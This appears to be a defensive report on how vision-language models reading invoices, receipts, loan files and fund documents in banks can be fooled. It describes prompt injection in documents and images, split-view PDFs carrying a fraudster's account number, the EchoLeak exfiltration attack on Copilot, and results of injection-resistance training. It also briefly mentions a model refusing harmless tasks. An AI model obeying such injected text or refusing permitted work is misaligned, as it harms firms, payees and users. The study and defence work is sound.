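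The risk of manipulation depends heavily on what the organisers ask the AI to produce. The AAAI conference gave every paper submitted for 2026 an AI review without a score, alongside the human reviews. The organisers run the model themselves, so they can give it page images and screen each file first. Leaving out the score removes the number that most of these attacks try to raise. An attack could still remove criticisms from the AI review, and the human reviewers would then have to find those weaknesses themselves.

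## What could a bad document do in a bank or an accounts department?

In a bank or an accounts department, a model's answer can lead to a payment, a loan or a trade. The harm from a bad document depends largely on whether anyone checks it against a source the sender doesn't control, and on whether the firm can undo the result.

A bad document may be a forgery that would fool a person as well as the model, a genuine document that the model misreads, or a document designed to fool only the model. All three can occur in the workflows below.

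| Workflow | Who supplies the document | What the model decides | Independent source | Can the firm undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | The supplier, or someone posing as one | Whom to pay, how much and into which account | Purchase order and supplier record | Usually, if the real supplier got the money; often not, if a fraudster did |
| Assessing a loan or identity | The applicant | Who the applicant is and what they earn | Employer, bank or tax office | A refusal, yes; a loan to an invented person, rarely |
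| Investment research | The company or fund | What a figure is and what it refers to | The issuer's website or a data supplier | A spreadsheet, yes; a trade, only at the current price |

### Paying an invoice

Larkfield, a supplier, emails a customer an invoice for £4,800. A vision-language model extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, and the accounts software compares them with the customer's records. A person approves the payment and the bank sends it.

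If the model misreads the amount on an invoice, comparing it with the purchase order should catch the error. Electricity bills and lawyers' fees often have no purchase order, so an error there is more likely to get through, but an honest supplier will normally refund an overpayment. A single misread character in an international account number is unlikely to do harm, because the number contains check digits that almost always reveal the error.

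A fraudster's account number is real, so its check digits are correct. The only way to detect the fraud is to compare the number with the supplier record. This check is weak for the first invoice from a new supplier and for any letter announcing new bank details, because in both cases the sender also supplies the bank details for the record.

A split-view invoice can mislead the clerk who approves it. If the fraudster's account number appears only in the extracted text, the page will still match the supplier record, and a clerk who compares the two may approve a payment to the wrong account. The check works only if the clerk compares the supplier record with the account number in the payment instruction.

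### How common are AI-made receipts?

Expense claims are easier to fake than invoices, because the employee supplies the receipt and the employer usually has no record of the purchase. Most of the published figures are also about expense claims, though many come from software sellers.

PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* reports figures from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software. None of the fake documents AppZen flagged in March 2025 were AI-made. By mid-May 2026 the share was 70.8%, based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. AppZen's figure for September 2025 was about 14%, according to *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025) from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

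These figures do not fully support the PYMNTS headline. They give the AI-made share of the fakes that one company, AppZen, caught. That share would rise if AppZen got better at recognising AI images, or if the same dishonest employees switched to AI from other tools. Before AI, they generally used templates from disreputable websites, according to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026).

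Employees claimed $148,143 on the 1,471 receipts, or about $101 each. Dagens PS's *Arméchef förfalskade kvitton för 83 000 kronor* gives an average of $182 for fakes made from templates, and notes that small claims pass more easily through automatic approval. These figures are claims, not confirmed losses.

The same Swedish article describes an actual loss that involved no AI. A former manager in the Norwegian army admitted using an ordinary PDF editor to remove his family's names from the flight and accommodation documents for a holiday in Orlando, so that it looked like a work trip. The army paid him 82,393 kroner, about $8,800, and found out only because an employee happened to come across the receipts.

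### Can a model spot a forgery?

Some models can detect receipts that AI has made from scratch, mainly by spotting sums that don't add up. In February 2026, Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested five VLMs and 30 people on 935 AI-made receipts and 300 real ones (*GPT4o-Receipt*). The image generator drew numbers that looked plausible, but the totals were often wrong. People were better than any of the models at seeing visual differences between real and fake receipts, but the best models did better overall because they checked the arithmetic.

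The models differed enormously. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 2.3% of the real receipts, while Grok 4 caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged 90.3% of the real ones. Llama 4 Scout missed 89% of the fakes. The highest F1, 0.975, went to a model that the paper calls Claude Sonnet 4, although the identifier it lists is for Sonnet 4.6. That score is less impressive than it looks because three-quarters of the receipts were fake. A detector that called every receipt fake would have an F1 of

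2 × 935 ÷ (2 × 935 + 300) ≈ 0.86

A forger can also correct the sums, or change one number on a genuine receipt. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AIForge-Doc*, used AI image editors to change a number in 4,061 genuine receipts and forms, and each edit cost about one cent. GPT-4o was hardly better than guessing at telling altered images from genuine ones, with an AUROC of 0.509. Two specialised detectors scored 0.751 and 0.563.

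Wu and colleagues conclude that VLMs can't detect these forgeries, but they tested only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Changing one price at random should often make a receipt's total wrong, so a newer model that checks the arithmetic might do better. But the forgers' tools have improved too. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a study of more than 3,000 documents altered with OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2, in which people were right 50.1% of the time and OpenAI's own model accepted nearly 85% of the fakes.

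Detectors of AI-generated images that were trained on ordinary photographs do worse on documents. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used AI models to regenerate 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects, and set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real images. On average, the strongest detector caught 73% of the AI-made versions of ordinary photographs but only 59% of the AI-made documents. Traces of AI were concentrated in small areas, often around dense text, but many detectors analyse only the centre of an image.

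At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 receipts were AI-made, the detector would flag 59 of them and also 495 genuine ones.

People also mistake real documents for fakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, participants called real receipts and lists synthetic 51.3% of the time. They often pointed to creases, warped paper and uneven text, which are normal on a printed receipt. Telling staff to look harder for flaws could therefore make this mistake more common. A call to the merchant, or a card statement showing the payment, is much better evidence than the look of the paper.

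### Assessing a loan or an identity

A loan applicant usually supplies all the documents, so payslips and bank statements that agree with one another may all come from the same forger. The lender's model extracts the name, income and balances, and may check whether the documents are consistent. An underwriter then decides whether they are credible enough to justify the loan.

*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do the last step. The researchers started with 47 genuine documents belonging to one of them, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms from 12 issuers. AI agents replaced his identity with those of three fictitious applicants but left the amounts, dates and balances unchanged. This produced 134 forged PDFs with the original fonts and layout.

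Three experienced underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's file. They knew it was for research, but not that anyone had altered the documents. They found no problem in 115 of their 132 judgements, and cited something the editing had changed in only 14 (10.6%). The editing had left contradictions in many account and tax numbers, and the researchers deliberately kept them in.

| Contradiction in the numbers | Documents judged | Reviewer cited a real edit |
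|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only with another document in the file | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

All 14 came from mismatched numbers. Reviewers also said seven savings statements looked cropped or had odd backgrounds, but the genuine statements looked that way too.

Three people are too few to estimate how often underwriters miss forgeries. They were freelancers paid $25 or $30 to review more than 40 documents, in a task advertised as taking one to three hours. With a real application, they could have asked for more information. The file contained no untouched documents, so the study can't measure false alarms. Several of the researchers work with Scam.ai, which sells forgery detection and also contributed to both receipt studies.

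The results still suggest that software can be useful, because a program can easily compare every account number across 45 documents, a tedious job for a person. But a careful forger would leave no contradictions, and then only the employer or bank that supposedly issued the document could confirm whether it is genuine.

Misreading is a separate risk. If a model mistakes a payslip's year-to-date total for the monthly salary, the lender may offer far too large a loan. The opposite error could lead the lender to refuse an honest applicant, who can correct the mistake only after learning what it was.

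An applicant could also send a split-view payslip that shows a salary of £2,600 but has £6,200 in its extracted text. If the underwriter phones the employer to check the £2,600, the employer will confirm it, but the model will still use £6,200 to calculate what the applicant can afford. As with the invoice, the person checking has to use the figure that the model used.

Identity documents are harder to forge convincingly, at least with freely available tools. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that several open-source image models couldn't reproduce the fine textures and material details that document examiners look for. But those details disappear in a poor photograph, so a bank that accepts blurred phone pictures loses much of this protection.

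Many identity checks also compare the document with a photograph of the applicant's face. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), six VLMs detected an average of only 50.4% of the faces generated by Gemini 3. The test used portraits, not identity documents, and didn't include the specialised checks that banks buy. Those checks may also perform worse in everyday use than on benchmarks, a problem that the survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) calls a "Reality Gap".

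### Extracting figures for investment research

An analyst comparing 60 funds might ask a model for the entry fee, annual charges and past returns of each. Forgery is a smaller worry here, because the analyst can download the documents from the fund company or the regulator. All the fund documents that Mouilleron and colleagues used were on official websites that required no login.

The main risk is therefore that a model misreads a genuine document. For example, it might take a 1% entry fee from the row for the wrong share class when the right fee is 3%. A client investing €25,000 would then expect to pay €250 but be charged €750. Models are weakest at reading charts, and a wrong figure early in a conversation can make later answers wrong too. In the French tests, conversations ran for five to ten turns and each question required a calculation, so an analyst could see a plausible result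 but not the misread number behind it.

Listed companies in the US and the EU also publish their main accounts as tagged data, in which each figure has a machine-readable label. An analyst can check the model's revenue figure against that data in seconds. Figures that appear only in a chart or a presentation often have no tagged version to check against.

A company could also publish a report that people read correctly but models misread, for instance by hiding a lower debt figure in the text that software extracts. This would carry a serious legal risk, because the evidence would be on the company's own website. But one file could mislead every investor whose software extracts text in the same way, whereas an altered invoice usually reaches one customer. Accidental misreadings can also spread widely if many firms use the same model.

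### When the model chooses an action

In many workflows, the model picks from a list such as "approve", "hold" and "reject" instead of writing text. Some companies now sell decision models for this purpose, which return a choice, a probability or a score. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily someone can change these models' decisions by altering the inputs.

The image tests began with 160 images, each with a question. Most showed invented scenes, screenshots or geometry problems, and only 15 showed tables from financial reports. The researchers made 25 versions of each image by adding blur, noise and other ordinary damage, and counted a failure if any version changed the model's answer from right to wrong. They also reported a stricter rate, which excluded versions that other models couldn't answer correctly either.

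By the stricter measure, ordinary damage caused failures on 25% to 47% of all image questions, depending on which of five models answered. On the financial tables the range was 24% to 83%, but those figures are very rough because there were only 15 tables, each tested in two answer formats. Blur did the most harm.

Lan and colleagues then wrote short instructions on the images, telling the model which wrong answer to choose. They tried 48 versions per image, varying the wording, position and size. Between 30% and 79% of the images had at least one version that made the model choose the attacker's answer, again by the stricter measure. The writing was visible, so a person looking at the image might have noticed it.

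A model that handles damaged images well can still follow an attacker's instructions. A decision model from Perplexity made errors on 3.2% of a selected set of damaged and altered images, the lowest rate of the 17 models tested. But it chose the attacker's answer 45.7% of the time when the instruction was in the question, which an outside supplier normally can't edit.

None of the image tasks involved approving an invoice, and the benchmark measures single decisions, not what happens next. A wrong "approve" costs nothing if the accounts software then blocks the payment because the account number is new, but it could cost £4,800 if there is no other check before the money is sent.

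### Agents that can start payments

Pintore and colleagues argue that in a fully automated system, an altered invoice could lead an AI agent to authorise a payment nobody wanted. They point to the Agents Payments Protocol (AP2), a published standard that lets AI agents start financial transactions. Their experiments involved no payments.

Encryption and integrity checks wouldn't prevent this, because the sender is the attacker and alters the file before sealing it. They show only that nobody has changed the file since then. A valid digital signature may help identify a dishonest supplier afterwards.

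The simulated bank in *Render Before Reading* is closer to a real payment, and some attacks there worked even on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on human attackers. Few people would spend that to redirect one £4,800 invoice, but it could be worth spending for a £2 million construction payment, or for wording that works on hundreds of companies.

An agent's speed also adds to the risk. A clerk who pays 60 invoices a day may become suspicious when three suppliers announce new bank details in the same week. An agent could pay 2,000 invoices overnight and make the same mistake in all of them. A fraudster may have moved the money before anyone reads the log.

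### Why no confirmed losses are public

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a prompt injection in a financial document causing a loss. The evidence for this risk comes from experiments and demonstrations, and the known losses come from ordinary forgery.

It is hard to tell how often attacks through documents succeed. A company that paid the wrong account would probably record the loss as invoice fraud or a data-entry error. To find the real cause, it would need the original file and the exact text or image that the model received, and many systems may not keep the model's input. Banks also have little reason to publicise a successful attack.

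A rough calculation shows how weak the silence is as evidence. Suppose there were 20 such losses in a year, and each had a 2% chance of being recognised and made public. If the cases were independent, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so a year without a single report would be the most likely outcome. It does suggest that these attacks haven't yet caused hundreds of large losses, since some of those would probably have come out.

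### What financial supervisors require

Financial rules generally hold a firm responsible for a model's results, even if another company built the model. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It covers outside technology services, which would normally include a VLM that a bank uses through an API. The bank stays fully responsible for its legal duties and must keep a register of its technology contracts. For important functions, it must also have the right to inspect the supplier and a plan for ending its use of the service.

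Since May 2024, supervisory statement SS1/23 from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. These banks should keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers validate them. A senior manager must be accountable for the whole framework, which also covers models bought from suppliers.

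A bank could follow these rules and still miss the problems described here if it validates a model only on clean documents with no deceptive content. The input the model receives can also change when the supplier updates the software that prepares files for it, or when a file exceeds a certain length, so a validation report may no longer describe the system in use.

The law gives loan applicants some protection if a model misreads their documents. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, and to keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months. If the stated reason is "insufficient income", an applicant whose payslip the model misread can at least object. EU data protection law generally lets people ask for human review of a significant decision that a machine made alone.

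The international standard on money laundering requires banks to verify identity using reliable and independent sources. A model's assessment that a passport photograph looks genuine is hardly an independent source, because it is based on the image the applicant supplied.

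## Which safeguards limit the damage?

Scanning files and reading pages as images reduce the number of bad documents that reach a model, but some will get through. The damage they do depends on how a firm checks the model's answers and what actions the model can take.

### Comparing two readings

A firm can have two programs read the same page and hold the document if they disagree. On the stamped Larkfield invoice, an OCR program might read the total as £4,300.00 and a VLM might read it as £4,800.00. At least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Here £4,800.00 is correct, because the invoice lists £4,000.00 plus £800.00 in tax. If both programs read £4,800.00 and missed the stamp, the comparison wouldn't flag the invoice and the customer would pay twice.

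Two models can also make the same error. For example, if the reference on the invoice is PAPRE-204, two VLMs might both write PAPER-204 because PAPER is far more common in their training data. Their outputs would match, so the wrong reference would go into the accounts.

The value of a second reader therefore depends on how often its errors coincide with those of the first. Suppose each reader gets the total wrong on 2% of 10,000 invoices, which is 200 invoices each. If the errors are independent, both readers will be wrong on about

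0.02 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 4

invoices, and staff will have to look at about 392 on which only one is wrong. If half of each reader's errors are the same mistake on the same invoice, 100 wrong totals will get through, and staff will look at about 200 invoices.

Two document-reading systems of different types, such as traditional OCR and a VLM, probably share fewer errors than two of the same type. Traditional OCR can also favour familiar words, but it is usually less likely than a VLM to change PAPRE to PAPER, while a VLM is better at identifying which number is the total. The two aren't fully independent, though, because developers train some VLMs on text transcribed by OCR models.

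For split-view PDFs, Liu and Ming propose a longer-term defence: checking that the extracted text is consistent with the rendered page. They define extracted text as faithful if it contains no important claim that is missing from the page or contradicts it, and omits nothing that would change the result of the task. A program that only checks whether the same words and numbers appear in both would miss a changed reading order, such as one that swaps the prices of envelopes and paper, because the words and numbers stay the same.

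Comparing whole pages is slow and produces many false alarms. When T-Tech compared text layers with OCR output, only 40% of pages passed. Comparing only the most important fields, such as the amount and the account number, reduces the work. Ordinary software should make the comparison, because a model would also have to read any instructions in the document. However, comparing readings cannot expose a fraudster's account number printed clearly on the page, no matter how many readers are used.

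### Linking each value to its place on the page

Software can link every extracted value to the place on the page where it appears. A clerk who clicks on the total then sees it outlined on the invoice and can check it in seconds.

Links also help to expose invented text. If a coffee stain covers the payment terms and the model writes "30 days", there are no printed words to link to. But a model that invents a value may also invent a plausible location for it, so it is safer for separate software to search the page's OCR output for each value. If the model changes a printed PAPRE-204 to PAPER-204 and the OCR has read the code correctly, the search will find no match, and the software can send the invoice to a person.

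The link has to open the rendered page. On a split-view invoice, the page would show the supplier's real account number, which differs from the one in the model's output, whereas the extracted text would show the fraudster's number and seem to confirm the output.

A correct link doesn't prove that the value answers the question, as with the lease whose notice period a later amendment had shortened. Charts are also difficult because they often have no printed number to link to. The main drawback is an extra OCR stage, which some firms adopted VLMs partly to avoid.

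### Sums, registers and known bank details

Checks against other information can catch errors that every reader makes. The table shows which of three checks would reveal each problem with a Larkfield invoice.

| Problem | Adding up the amounts | Purchase order and payment history | Supplier's bank details on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total misread as £4,300 | Yes | Yes | No |
| One digit of the account number misread | No | No | Yes |
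| A fraudster's account number | No | No | Yes |
| Every amount doubled | No | Yes | No |
| Invoice already paid | No | Yes | No |

Ordinary software should check the arithmetic, because a VLM might change a figure to make the total match. These checks cover only a few fields, though, and Jin and colleagues found that they helped little overall.

These checks cost almost nothing to run, but someone has to keep the records accurate. Before changing a supplier's bank details, staff should call a number they already have, not the one in the letter announcing the change. Registers can help with other documents too, such as when a lender looks up a borrower's company number. But no register lists what a contract's liability clause says, so someone has to read it.

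### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Checking a model's answer does not stop the model from following an instruction in a document to take some other action, such as forwarding a file. Developers try to prevent this by training models to ignore instructions in documents.

An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, trains a model on documents with injected instructions, so that it learns to prefer answering the user over obeying the injection. To preserve the model's abilities, the method also keeps it close to the original model. But the original model obeys injections, so this pulls the trained model back towards the behaviour the developers want to remove. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, keep the model close to a different target:

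P(answer | document with injection) = P₀(answer | same document without injection)

Here P is the target for the trained model and P₀ is the original model. The researchers can calculate the right-hand side because they added the injections themselves and have the clean copies.

They also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, another AI model tried 240 versions of the injected instruction against a small Llama model, and they used the most effective one for training. They reused these attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows attack success rates for three versions of that model with reasoning off.

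| Test | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts per task | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, 1,838 fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Image attack to reveal private information, up to 1,600 attempts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Image attack to misuse a tool, up to 1,600 attempts | 96% | 77% | 0% |

The image results matter most for documents. These tests used the attack from *Repeat-After-Me*, which adds a visible line to a document image and worked well against leading commercial models. Chen and colleagues trained the model only on text and were surprised that the protection carried over to images. Accuracy on clean document images fell only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.2%. But the same lead researcher developed both the attack and the defence, so tests with other image attacks would be useful.

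The 8.8% on AgentDojo is seven tasks out of 80. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the model also finished what the user had asked for, so the user might not have noticed the attack. SecPO raised the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which is unlikely to deter someone trying to redirect a £4,800 payment. SecPO also relies on the software to label the document as untrusted, and it doesn't protect against false facts.

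Training can also make a model refuse ordinary work. In AgentDyn, a test of 60 harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, a difference of eight tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals.

### Why a low success rate is not enough

Commercial models became much more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. The table uses figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The first two rows come from different tests, while the last three share a benchmark.

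| Model and release date | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Not given | 20.0% after 15 |

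Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. These tests cover AI agents in general, so their results may not apply to invoices or contracts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Opus 4.5, with *p* = 4.7%, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent, probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while attacks soon succeed in others. An attacker can look for the easier situations and can also learn from each failure, which is not included in the formula.

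An attacker also doesn't have to keep trying the same company. If he sends one document to each of 1,000 companies and each has a 0.2% chance of being deceived, he can expect two successes. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 86%.

Safeguards in the software around the model can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. According to VentureBeat, they cut the rate for Opus 4.8 in a web browser from 31.5% to 0.5% per attempt. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 3.7% for the model alone and zero across 129 scenarios with two added safeguards, one that scans incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Safeguards did much less for Opus 4.6, where 57.1% of attacks through a graphical interface still succeeded by the 200th attempt.

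In OpenAI's own tests, attacks through outside material remain harder to stop than direct attacks by a user. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of the indirect attacks and about 0.05% of the direct ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to assume that they can't fully prevent prompt injection. In its December 2025 guidance, David C writes that this may never be possible, that no product can remove the risk, and that buyers should beware of any that claims to "stop" such attacks. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

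The 2026 results are consistent with this advice, since they show lower attack success rates but no guarantee of protection. Chen and colleagues also say the problem isn't solved.

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. He recommends limiting those powers with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He quotes a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Larkfield can send its customer an invoice but can't read the customer's other files or make payments from the customer's bank account, so a model reading that invoice shouldn't be able to do those things either.

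He also recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal them before they succeed.

### EchoLeak and the separation of powers

A system that reads outsiders' messages and has access to private data can leak that data to an attacker, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could put private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded the address without a click, which sent the information to the attacker. This attack, known as EchoLeak, used text, not page images.

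In the public vulnerability record, Microsoft writes that the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network" (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US standards agency NIST rated it 7.5, partly because NIST did not count any effect beyond the vulnerable component.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both made it public in June. EchoLeak was a demonstration against a real product, though the paper's title calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. A June 2025 assessment in the vulnerability record lists no known exploitation.

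Microsoft already had a detector for injected instructions and a filter for links, but EchoLeak got past both. The attack also needed the assistant to be able to read an email from an outsider, read private files and send data out. It would have failed if any one of these abilities had been missing.

Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as detectors, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The company says it designs its systems so that an injection can succeed without harming customers. For example, it blocks known ways of sending data out through images and links, and lets organisations control which files Copilot can use.

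A firm could apply the same principle to invoices by splitting the work:

1. A VLM reads the invoice and returns only the supplier's name, the amount, the date and the account number, each in a fixed format. It has no access to the internet, other files or the payment system.
2. Ordinary software compares these values with the purchase order and the supplier record.
3. A separate program prepares the payment without ever receiving the invoice.

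A VLM that has no means of sending files or making payments can't carry out an instruction in an invoice to do either. But a false account number would still fit the fixed output format, so checking it against the supplier record is essential. The fixed format also matters because a free-text notes field could carry an instruction to another model later in the process.

These limits make the system less useful. A VLM with no access to existing contracts can't be used to check whether a supplier's new terms are worse than the old ones. Reddy and Gujral note a similar loss when an organisation stops Copilot from using external messages.

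### When do people catch mistakes?

Where other defences aren't enough, Microsoft asks the user to approve an action. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Approval wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left as soon as Copilot's answer appeared. Approval also helps only if the user has the information needed to spot the problem, such as both the account number in a payment instruction and the one on file.

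People seem to catch more errors when they can see the conflicting evidence together. In Ren and colleagues' small study of forged loan files, reviewers noticed edits much more often when the contradiction was within one document than when it was between two, so software that shows mismatches side by side should help.

The reviewers in that study saw no AI answer, so the study doesn't show whether they would have overruled one. People often accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. They are more likely to do this when the model is usually right and when its mistakes look plausible, as PAPER-204 does in place of PAPRE-204. Time pressure adds to the problem. T-Tech estimates that correcting a wrong value takes a worker more than three times as much effort as confirming a right one, so a busy worker has a reason to click "confirm". Some people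 don't check at all, like the local lawyer in the Pennsylvania case, who signed an AI-assisted brief without verifying its citations.

One remedy is to have the clerk type the value from the page before seeing the model's answer, which turns the review into an independent reading. On T-Tech's figures, typing a field costs *x* and confirming a correct one costs 0.3*x*. For an invoice with ten fields, all of which the model has read correctly, typing the amount and the account number and confirming the other eight would cost

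2*x* + 8 × 0.3*x* = 4.4*x*

compared with 3*x* for confirming all ten and 10*x* for typing them all. The extra 1.4*x* pays for a proper check of the two fields where an error is most expensive.

A firm can also test its reviewers by adding records with known errors to their normal work, after making sure none can lead to a real payment. If a clerk catches 30 of 50 planted errors, that clerk would miss roughly 40 of every 100 similar errors by the model.
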